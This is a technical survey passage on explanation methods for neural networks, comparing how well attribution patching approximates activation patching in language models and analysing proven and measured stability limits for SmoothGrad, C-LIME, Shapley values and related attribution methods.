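| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
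|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Attribution patching can be nearly perfect for one kind of component and useless for another in the same model. Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, is difficult for both methods.

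Nanda had suspected that LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations, caused much of attribution patching's error in the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and found that attribution patching was no more accurate there.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, say that attribution patching's errors come from the curvature of the whole network downstream of the component. This curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task, with 15% to 22% on IOI and 42% to 69% on recalling facts. Errors of this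 size can hide an important component. For example, one head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

Results for one architecture may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between the two methods in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect where the true effect was negative.

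The effects of patching single neurons are often easier to approximate than those of patching whole heads or layers. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On subject-verb agreement, replacing the 32 largest estimates in a layer with exact patches reduced the summed error to 1% of the summed effects. This may be because patching one neuron changes the computation very little, and the second-order term of the Taylor expansion shrinks with the square of the change. But the size of the change doesn't fully determine the error, since factual recall took 5,664 exact patches per layer to reach the same accuracy.

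### Repairs

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, addresses two specific causes. For saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses gradients only for the steps after that. In the sigmoid example, this gives the full change of 0.995. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate is $10 - 9.975 = 0.025$, which is 20 times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. In a model with 11 layers, this raises the component's score to about 1.0. The new score overstates the true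 effect, but a user who verifies the top-ranked components by patching will catch the error. With a score near zero, the component would not be checked.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied Integrated Gradients to edges in a method called EAP-IG. On many tasks, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits (sets of components that reproduce a behaviour) than single gradients did, though activation patching sometimes still did better. EAP-IG moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, so all components change at once, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes. Unlike integration in the sigmoid example, it therefore does not recover the effect of each patch exactly. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the running example were two activations that shrank to zero together in a straight line, $x_1$ would score 8, whereas patching it alone would give 12. Integrating separately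 for each component would give 12, but the computation needed would again grow with the number of components.

RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces derivatives with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. For an activation function such as GELU, the rule uses the output divided by the input, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point rather than the slope at that point. The gains in the table are largest for MLP outputs, where this rule applies directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP also works well for edges in Llama 3.1.

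Zhang and Wang add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, splitting the correction into several small steps if necessary. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with one step and to 3.5% with five. On IOI in the smaller Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. By their count, each step of the correction takes two backward passes per head. Patching a head is exact and takes one forward pass, so it seems the better choice for a short list of suspect heads.

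In their tests on facts, the error in Gemma-2-2B stayed at 41% even when they integrated the gradient over ten points along each head's own path. With enough points, this integral must equal the effect of the patch. Either ten points are far too few, or the gradients and the patches did not measure quite the same intervention. If the interventions differed, the high error rates on facts would overstate how poor attribution patching is.

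The newest repair, Guided-AP by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, uses exact patches to correct unchecked estimates. It relies on the fact that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. The method patches a small representative sample, adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, and uses its remaining patches to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time for verification alone. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%, with exact patches for about 1% of the neurons. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma-2-9B, so the benefit is mostly in the smaller ones. Corrections learned from earlier prompts are riskier, since they cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on facts but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

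In practice, most researchers still use gradients to screen all components and patch only a short list.

### When patching itself misses a component

All these repairs try to match the effect of patching one component, but that effect can itself be misleading. Edin and colleagues describe an attention head with weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ on three tokens whose values are $(1, 1, 0)$, so its output is 1. If we suppress one of the first two attention scores, softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. The gradient with respect to each score is also zero. The output changes only if we suppress both. Occlusion fails on $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for the same reason.

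GIM estimates what would happen if several components changed together. It flattens the attention weights during the backward pass. With weights of $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, for instance, the gradient for each of the first two scores becomes 0.08 instead of zero. GIM also halves the gradient at products such as query times key, which corrects the estimate from 360 to 180.

Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieves the best results so far on the circuit task of *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, replaces the rest with their values from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. Yet Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons with single patches. The two findings are compatible, because a component with a working backup has little effect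 alone but may be essential to a circuit that leaves the backup out. Single patches are therefore the appropriate test of how well a method predicts the effect of disabling one head, but a small set of components meant to reproduce the behaviour should be tested as a whole.

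## Proved limits on how much an explanation can change

Agarwal and colleagues used the equality of SmoothGrad and C-LIME to prove that both methods are stable. Their result limits the explanation's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of the distance the explanation moves to the distance the input moves. Suppose the length of the model's gradient never exceeds $M$, and the noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their theorem then says that both expected explanations have a Lipschitz constant of at most

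$$\frac{M}{2\sigma}.$$

Doubling the noise halves the limit, and the number of features $d$ does not appear in it. The plain gradient has no such limit. The slope of $f(x) = |x|$, for example, never exceeds 1 in size, but it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so inputs on either side of zero get opposite explanations however close they are.

The stated constant is too small by a factor of about 1.6, because the proof contains a mistake.

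### The missing factor

The expected explanation at $x$ is the average gradient under a Gaussian density $p$ centred at $x$. At a second input $x'$, the gradients are the same and only the density changes, to $q$. So

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| = \Bigl\| \int \nabla f(a) \, \bigl( p(a) - q(a) \bigr) \, da \Bigr\| \leq M \int |p(a) - q(a)| \, da.$$

This step is correct. Agarwal and colleagues then equate the last integral with the total variation distance between the two Gaussians, but total variation is half of that integral. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. For two Gaussians whose centres are a distance $r$ apart, KL equals $r^2 / (2\sigma^2)$,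 so total variation is at most $r / (2\sigma)$. The bound on the integral should therefore be twice as large, $r / \sigma$.

The function $|x|$ with $M = \sigma = 1$ shows that the stated limit fails. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so SmoothGrad's expected value at $x$ is

$$P(a > 0) - P(a < 0) = 2\Phi(x) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This is 0 at $x = 0$ and 0.080 at $x = 0.1$. The stated constant of 0.5 allows a movement of only 0.05. Readers can check the figure by typing `2*NORM.S.DIST(0.1,TRUE)-1` into a spreadsheet. The corner at zero is not to blame, since rounding it off over a tiny interval leaves the result almost unchanged.

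Restoring the factor of 2 gives a constant of $M/\sigma$. We can do slightly better by computing the integral exactly. The two Gaussians differ only along the line through their centres, so the problem has one dimension whatever $d$ is. Two bell curves a distance $r$ apart cross halfway between their centres, which gives

$$\int |p - q| = 2 \left( 2 \Phi\!\left( \frac{r}{2\sigma} \right) - 1 \right) \leq \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \, \frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

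The corrected Lipschitz constant is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \, \frac{M}{\sigma} \approx 0.80 \, \frac{M}{\sigma}.$$

For the function $|x|$, the bound allows the explanation to change by at most 0.0798 between the inputs 0 and 0.1, and the actual change is 0.0797. No smaller constant in the bound would work for every model.

Agarwal and colleagues' main conclusion, that the limit does not depend on the dimension, still holds after the correction. But $M$ can grow with the number of features. For example, the sum of $d$ features has a gradient of length $\sqrt{d}$.

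### Models that jump

Decision trees have no useful gradient, and their jumps violate any limit on a model's steepness. C-LIME is still stable on such models if their outputs are bounded.

C-LIME's expected weights are the gradient of the blurred model $f_\sigma$, so the rate at which they change is the second derivative of $f_\sigma$. Differentiating the Gaussian density twice gives this second derivative along any direction of unit length:

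$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[ (Z^2 - 1) \, f(a) \bigr].$$

Here $Z$ is the noise along that direction, divided by $\sigma$, so it is a standard normal variable. If every output lies between $-B$ and $B$, the second derivative is at most

$$\frac{B}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}|Z^2 - 1| = 4 \varphi(1) \, \frac{B}{\sigma^2} \approx 0.97 \, \frac{B}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is a Lipschitz constant for C-LIME, and it too is free of $d$.

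A classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting 0.5 from it doesn't change the explanation, so we can take $B = 0.5$. The constant is then about $0.48/\sigma^2$. For the step function with $\sigma = 1$, C-LIME's weight at $x$ is $\varphi(x)$. It falls from 0.242 at $x = 1$ to 0.218 at $x = 1.1$, a change of 0.024, which is within the limit of 0.048. SmoothGrad returns 0 everywhere for the step function, so its explanation is perfectly stable but gives no information.

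When a model is continuous and has bounded outputs, both limits apply to both methods, and a user can take the smaller one. The ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001 has $M = 1{,}000$. With $\sigma = 1$, the first limit is about 800 and the second is 0.48. Both limits concern expected values, so an explanation computed from a few noisy copies of the input can change much more.

### What the limit allows

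The running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2$, satisfies neither condition, because its gradient and its output both grow without limit. SmoothGrad is no more stable than the plain gradient for this function, because the noise only adds the constant $\sigma^2$ to the second score. A change of input therefore moves both explanations by exactly the same amount. Averaging helps when the slope fluctuates within the neighbourhood, but here the slope changes steadily.

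For models that do satisfy the conditions, a limit without $d$ in it can still be weak for large inputs, because a change to many features adds up to a long distance. Take a 224 × 224 colour photograph with values from 0 to 1, and SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.15$. Brightening every colour value by one of its 255 steps is invisible, but it moves the photograph a distance of

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52,$$

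or ten times $\sigma$. The two Gaussians then hardly overlap, and the exact form of the limit gives $2M$. Any two gradients of length at most $M$ satisfy that anyway. To guarantee that the explanation moves by less than a tenth of $M$, the change must be shorter than about 0.019, which is five steps in a single colour value.

The theorem is therefore useful for tables with a few dozen features, or for changes to a few pixels. It doesn't guarantee that an explanation will be stable under faint changes all over a photograph, although the explanation may still be stable.

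### Stability from a wider neighbourhood

Raising $\sigma$ lowers the limit because the explanation then describes a wider region, and the regions around two nearby inputs are nearly the same. At $x = 1$, the slope of $|x|$ is 1, but SmoothGrad returns 0.68 with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.08 with $\sigma = 10$. The value 0.08 is the right slope for a line fitted across a region where the function falls about as much as it rises, but it is a poor estimate of how the function changes just above 1.

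As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the Lipschitz constant goes to zero and all inputs get nearly the same explanation. A method that ignored the model and returned $(1, 0)$ for every loan applicant would have a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero. So stability is not evidence that an explanation is good, and comparing two methods by stability alone favours the one that smooths more.

How much detail the blur removes depends on its scale. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height of a ripple $\sin(\omega x)$ in the model's output by

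$$e^{-\sigma^2 \omega^2 / 2}.$$

A ripple with a wavelength of $6\sigma$ keeps 58% of its height, and one with a wavelength of $2\sigma$ keeps less than 1%. Whether this loses useful information depends on what the ripple represents. For example, a loan applicant would want to know about a threshold at which the lender's model starts to reject her.

In other cases, smoothing improves faithfulness as well as stability. One example is the ReLU network with the zigzag output, whose slope is always 11 or −9. If the input rises by 0.1, a slope of 11 implies that the output rises by 1.1, but it rises by only 0.1, give or take 0.01. SmoothGrad's expected slope of 1 is more stable and much closer to the model's actual rate of change over any distance larger than the zigzag's pieces.

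Yeh and colleagues prove a similar result. Their infidelity measure is the squared error in an attribution's predictions of the effect of perturbations. They define a robust version as the worst infidelity over small changes to the input. If the explanation is much more sensitive to such changes than the model is, this worst case cannot be small, so the explanation must be inaccurate at some nearby input.

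### The trade-off in published work

Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without further modification. For other models, they prove that composing the model with a kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but they argue that these may be less faithful. The Gaussian blur behind SmoothGrad is one such kernel. The kind of robustness the model needs depends on the explanation method. Gradient methods need the model's slope to change slowly, which is a different condition from the output changing slowly. For example, the output of $|x|$ never changes faster than its input, but its plain gradient jumps at $x = 0$.

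In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure the trade-off for images. They treat a heatmap as a sum of waves across the picture and compute its expected frequency, an average that is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones. They also define an explanation gap, the squared difference between the gradient of the real model and the gradient of the smoother model that a method implicitly explains. By definition, the plain gradient has a gap of zero. For other methods, the smoother model usually can't be written down, so they estimate the gap by how much the method changes the expected frequency of the plain gradient map.

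They trained two small convolutional networks on Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet photographs, one with ReLU units and the other with a smooth substitute. Both quantities in the table are in units of $10^{-4}$.

| | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Smooth units: frequency | Smooth units: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
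| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's maps smoother, but it also produced the largest gap of the seven methods tested. In the network with smooth units, the plain gradient was already smoother than SmoothGrad had been on the ReLU network, so there was little roughness left to remove. This supports the idea that changing the model can give smooth explanations without a gap, but it does not help someone who has to explain a ReLU network already in use. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 for a pretrained ResNet50 and only 0.001 for a vision transformer, so the gap from smoothing varies a lot between architectures.

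The estimate of the gap is crude. Mehrpanah and colleagues count the measure's insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it means that a heatmap shifted from the dog to the grass beside it would have a gap of zero. The small gap for Integrated Gradients shows that its maps are about as grainy as the plain gradient's, but it is little evidence that they highlight the same pixels. The definition also treats the gradient at the exact input as the truth. SmoothGrad's equivalence with C-LIME means that its scores are the best linear description of the model in a Gaussian neighbourhood, and a user who cares about that neighbourhood would call the plain gradient unfaithful instead.

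Stabilising an explanation can reduce its measured faithfulness only slightly. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests MeTFA, a procedure for stabilising the explanations of other methods. When applied to two image methods, MeTFA slightly worsened the usual scores, which are based on how the output changes as pixels are inserted or deleted in order of importance. A combined score stayed about the same. MeTFA did much better on versions of the scores that also take small input changes into account, but the paper itself proposes these robust scores, and they give an obvious advantage to a procedure meant to stabilise explanations.

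### Removing features instead of adding noise

For methods that remove features, it is enough to limit the steepness of the model. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so its output changes by at most $L r$ when the input moves a distance $r$. With a fixed baseline, every masked output then changes by at most $L r$ as well. Each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two masked outputs, so it changes by at most $2 L r$. With $d$ such scores, the explanation as a whole moves by at most

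$$2 \sqrt{d} \, L \, r.$$

The same limit holds for occlusion. RISE scores a feature by the average output over the masks that keep it. Its limit is half as large because its scores are averages of outputs rather than differences between outputs.

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, shows how much it matters that these methods do not use slopes. The table shows how the explanations change when the input moves from $(1.01, \, 1)$ to $(1, \, 1.01)$, a distance of 0.014, with all baselines set to zero.

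| Method | At $(1.01, \, 1)$ | At $(1, \, 1.01)$ | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $(1, \, 0)$ | $(0, \, 1)$ | 1.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | $(1.01, \, 0)$ | $(0, \, 1.01)$ | 1.43 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | $(0.503, \, 0.497)$ | $(0.497, \, 0.503)$ | 0.008 |
| Occlusion | $(0.01, \, 0)$ | $(0, \, 0.01)$ | 0.014 |
| Shapley value | $(0.51, \, 0.50)$ | $(0.50, \, 0.51)$ | 0.014 |

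Lin and colleagues' limit for the last two rows is 0.04. Integrated Gradients changes about a hundred times as much as the Shapley value, although both divide the same total among the features. This happens because a tiny change of input moves the whole path from the baseline to the other side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. Averaging along a path therefore doesn't always give the stability that averaging over a neighbourhood does.

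Lin and colleagues describe their limits as conservative. For a linear model, the Shapley value changes by at most $L r$, so their limit is too large by a factor of $2\sqrt{d}$, or about nine with 20 features.

For one method, a better limit follows from another inequality in the same paper. Lin and colleagues also treat all $2^d$ masked outputs as one long vector and multiply the distance it moves by a number that depends on the method. For the Banzhaf value, which is what LIME computes with equal weights, an intercept, no penalty and unlimited masks, the number is $2^{1 - d/2}$. If each masked output changes by at most $L r$, the long vector moves by at most $2^{d/2} L r$. The product is

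$$2^{1 - d/2} \cdot 2^{d/2} L \, r = 2 L \, r.$$

So the limit for this version of LIME, like the one for C-LIME, does not depend on the number of features, although the theorem lists it as $2\sqrt{d} \, L$, which does. On images, the limit holds only if the segments stay the same.

### How the filling changes the limit

Marginal filling has the same limits as a fixed baseline. The values it draws for absent features don't depend on the input, and an average of outputs that each change by at most $L r$ also changes by at most $L r$.

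With conditional filling, a change in the features that are present also changes the distribution from which the absent ones come. Lin and colleagues add a term for this. If the outputs lie within $\pm B$ and the total variation between the two filling distributions is at most $K r$, then $L$ becomes

$$L + 2 B K.$$

Agarwal and colleagues missed the factor of 2 in this formula, which is needed because Lin and colleagues define total variation as half of the integral.

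$K$ is zero if the features are independent, and it can be very large if they are not. For Gaussian data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues derive

$$K = \tfrac{1}{2} \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With two features of variance 1 and correlation 0.99, $K$ is about 5. For $L = B = 1$, the factor $L + 2BK$ is then 11, compared with 1 for marginal filling.

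Lin and colleagues compare two upper limits and conclude that conditional filling is less robust to input changes, but in this example the limit for conditional filling is far from tight. When $x_1$ rises by $r$, the distribution of $x_2$ keeps its shape and shifts up by $0.99 r$, so we can pair every old filled-in value with a new one that is $0.99 r$ higher. The two inputs in each pair are then $\sqrt{1 + 0.99^2} \, r \approx 1.41 r$ apart, so the average output changes by at most $1.41 L r$. The general formula gives a factor of 11 instead of 1.41 because it uses total variation, which counts two fillings as completely different even if they are close together. Conditional filling could cause larger jumps if the data form separate clusters and a small change in, say, income moves an applicant's likely values for everything else from one cluster to another.

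When the model changes instead of the input, conditional filling has a better guarantee than baseline or marginal filling. Lin and colleagues prove that with conditional filling, the explanation changes at most in proportion to the largest difference between the two models on realistic inputs. With baseline or marginal filling, the limit also depends on differences on impossible inputs. This is why conditional filling gave the same explanation, $(1, 1)$, for the models $x_1$ and $11 x_1 - 10 x_2$ when $x_2$ was a copy of $x_1$.

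### Finding the constant

All of these limits require a Lipschitz constant, which the user seldom knows. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, explains that multiplying the constants of an ordinary network's layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant, but the bound is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 2, the product is about a million.

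The alternative is to build the network from layers that never stretch distances, which makes $L = 1$ by design. With 20 features and a fixed baseline, Shapley values then move by at most 8.9 times the distance the input moves, and the equal-weight version of LIME by at most twice that distance. SmoothGrad and C-LIME with $\sigma = 1$ move by at most 0.8 times the distance. These limits aren't directly comparable with the first two, which are for contributions to the output rather than slopes. The developer has to choose this kind of network before training. Lin and colleagues suggest a milder measure, weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. This tends to lower $L$ but leaves its value unknown.

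### Certificates for the most important features

A Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once, whereas a certificate is a guarantee for one input. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate as a distance, computed on the deployed model, within which the prediction cannot change. They stress that it shows the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong stays confidently wrong throughout that distance. The same caution applies to certificates for explanations.

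Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify how many of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels remain among the top $K$ after any change of length at most $\rho$. Their method needs scores between 0 and 1, averaged over Gaussian noise. Such an average cannot change arbitrarily fast. If pixel $i$ has an average score $s_i$ and pixel $j$ has a lower one $s_j$, the order of the two is safe as long as

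$$\Phi^{-1}(s_i) - \Phi^{-1}(s_j) \geq \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}.$$

With scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the left side is 1.28, so the order survives any change of length up to $0.64\sigma$.

To extend the result from pairs to the top $K$, suppose that the pixel ranked $i$ is safely ahead of the pixel ranked $2K - i$. If the first $i$ pixels all stay in the top $K$, at least $i$ of the original $K$ remain. If one of them drops out, no pixel ranked $2K - i$ or lower can have entered, because it would have had to overtake the pixel that dropped out. At most $K - i - 1$ pixels can then be new, so at least $i + 1$ of the original $K$ remain.

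The averages can only be estimated from samples, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. With the 50 copies usual for SmoothGrad and a 224 × 224 image, two scores must differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the certificate to cover even a negligible change of input. Levine and colleagues therefore use 8,192 copies, which lowers the required difference to about 0.06. Even with this many copies, the certificates for ordinary SmoothGrad, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, were vacuous.

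To fix this, they simplify the map for each noisy copy before averaging. The pixels with the largest gradients, for instance the top tenth, get a 1 and all others get a 0. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it got a 1. This sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful certificates on ImageNet photographs. It discards the gradient's sign and its size within each copy, so the user learns which pixels consistently matter but not in which direction.

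The guarantee applies to the original network, which can have any architecture. It holds with 95% confidence and requires computing 8,192 gradients per image. Strictly, it compares the map the user computed with the ideal map of the changed image, which would take unlimited copies to compute. It also covers only tiny changes to the image. Levine and colleagues report results for $\rho = 0.03$, enough to change 58 of the image's 150,528 colour values by one step each. Brightening the whole image by one step is a change 50 times as large in Euclidean distance.

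### Certificates for adding features

Other certificates concern stability when the input stays fixed and the explanation is a set of selected features, such as the quarter of image patches with the highest scores. They concern whether the model's prediction from those features alone stays the same when others are added. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a picture of a loggerhead turtle. The patches LIME selected were enough to preserve the model's prediction, but adding three more changed it to "coral reef".

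An explanation is hard stable with radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the prediction. Checking every combination is infeasible, so Xue and colleagues proposed multiplicative smoothing in 2023, which replaces the model with a smoother one. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the new model averages the old model's predictions over random masks that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$. Adding a feature to the explanation then affects only a fraction $\lambda$ of the masks, so it changes each class probability by at most $\lambda$. After $r$ additions, the top class can have lost $r\lambda$ and its closest rival can have gained as much. The prediction is safe if the gap between them was larger than $2r\lambda$. Since the gap is never more than 1, the certified radius cannot exceed

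$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the method can certify at most two added features, and the model has to classify images with three quarters of the patches missing. Certifying ten features would require $\lambda = 0.05$. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy drops at such settings. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so a developer who wants it has to deploy that model instead of the original.

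Jin and colleagues relax the requirement. Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when one adds a random set of up to $r$ features. A user estimates it by drawing $N$ random sets and counting. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2 \epsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence, 150 runs of the model are enough, whatever the number of features. The method works on the original model and with any attribution method.

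On 2,000 ImageNet photographs divided into 196 patches, explanations from LIME and SHAP (Shapley values) had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all methods did better than random selection. LIME and SHAP's advantage is expected because they choose patches by their effect on masked images, and the test also uses masked images. On short texts, the methods performed similarly. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raised the rates with little loss of accuracy.

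An explanation can have a high stability rate even if adding one particular feature always changes the prediction. If an explanation contains 49 patches and one of the 147 others flips the prediction whenever it appears, a random addition of up to three patches includes that patch about 2% of the time, so the stability rate is about 98%. Jin and colleagues also offer a test for hard stability that needs only 22 draws at the same settings and passes if none of them changes the prediction. In this example it would pass about 64% of the time. The test certifies only that at most 10% of additions change the prediction, which is weaker than hard stability. That is adequate for ordinary variation in what the model gets to see, but not if an opponent might look for the one patch that matters.

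## Measured stability under random small input changes

The proven limits on how much an explanation can change are often loose and depend on constants that users seldom know. Many researchers therefore measure stability directly. They explain an input, change it slightly, explain it again and compare the two lists of scores. The measured stability depends heavily on how they compare the lists.

### Five measures

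Write $\phi(x)$ for the explanation at $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the explanation's Lipschitz constant restricted to a small region around one input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues leaves out the division:

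$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \leq r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|.$$

The plain gradient of a ReLU network can jump, which makes the first measure infinite. The second stays finite as long as the scores are bounded.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replace distances with relative changes. Their relative input stability is

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|, \; \epsilon_{\min} \right)},$$

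where the fractions divide entry by entry, $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Two variants change the denominator. Relative representation stability uses the relative change in the network's hidden activations, and relative output stability uses the change in its logits. Despite the names, a high value means an unstable explanation.

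The last two measures use only the ranking of the features. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that stay in the top $k$. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ before the change and $r_i'$ after it, and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i (r_i - r_i')^2}{d (d^2 - 1)}.$$

It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

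For the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2$, a move from $(2, 3)$ to $(2.1, 3)$ gives these results with a zero baseline:

| | Plain gradient | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at $(2, 3)$ | $(12, \; 4)$ | $(6, \; 6)$ | $(12, \; 12)$ |
| Scores at $(2.1, 3)$ | $(12.6, \; 4.41)$ | $(6.62, \; 6.62)$ | $(13.23, \; 13.23)$ |
| Distance moved | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| Distance moved per unit of input | 7.3 | 8.7 | 17.4 |
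| Relative change over relative input change | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Occlusion moves twice as far as the Shapley value only because its scores are twice as large. Both methods rate the two features as equally important before and after. The relative measure removes this difference, but it is too sensitive to changes in scores near zero. If an explanation moves from $(5, \; 0.001)$ to $(5, \; 0.003)$, the second score changes by 200%, though few users would notice.

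### Size and ranking can disagree

A logistic model with weights $(2, 1)$ outputs a probability $p$ whose gradient is $p(1 - p) \cdot (2, 1)$. If the input changes so that $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the gradient goes from $(0.18, \; 0.09)$ to $(0.32, \; 0.16)$. Each score grows by 78%, so the distance-based and relative measures show a large change. Top-$k$ overlap and rank correlation show no change, because the first feature still scores twice as much as the second. If the user explains the logit instead of the probability, the gradient is $(2, 1)$ at both inputs and none of the measures show a change.

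Ranking measures also penalise a method for near-ties, even when its scores barely change. For example, when the input of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ moves from $(1.01, \, 1)$ to $(1, \, 1.01)$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ changes by only 0.008, but the top feature changes and the rank correlation is −1.

The first three measures also require a maximum over infinitely many inputs. Researchers either search for it or take the largest value among random draws. In the running example, the plain gradient's local Lipschitz estimate approaches 8 in a very small region, with the largest change along the direction $(2, 1)$. The largest value among ten random directions is within 5% of this about nine times out of ten. Random draws do much worse in high dimensions. If a model's slope changes along only one direction, the largest value among 50 draws around a 224 × 224 colour photograph is typically less than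 1% of the true maximum. A low value from random draws therefore describes stability under ordinary noise and doesn't rule out a much larger change in some particular direction.

### The 2018 finding

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP and occlusion with gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. They concluded that the methods were mostly not robust, and that perturbation-based methods tended to be less stable than gradient-based ones. In one test they added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit. The explanations changed, most dramatically for LIME and occlusion, even though the network's probability for the predicted class barely changed.

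The main results came from a search for the worst nearby input, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The search covered 100 digits for all methods, but tabular data for LIME and SHAP only, because the models there were random forests, which have no useful gradients. It could compute 200 explanations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. A shorter search tends to find smaller changes in the explanation, so the smaller budget favoured LIME and SHAP, yet they still came out less stable.

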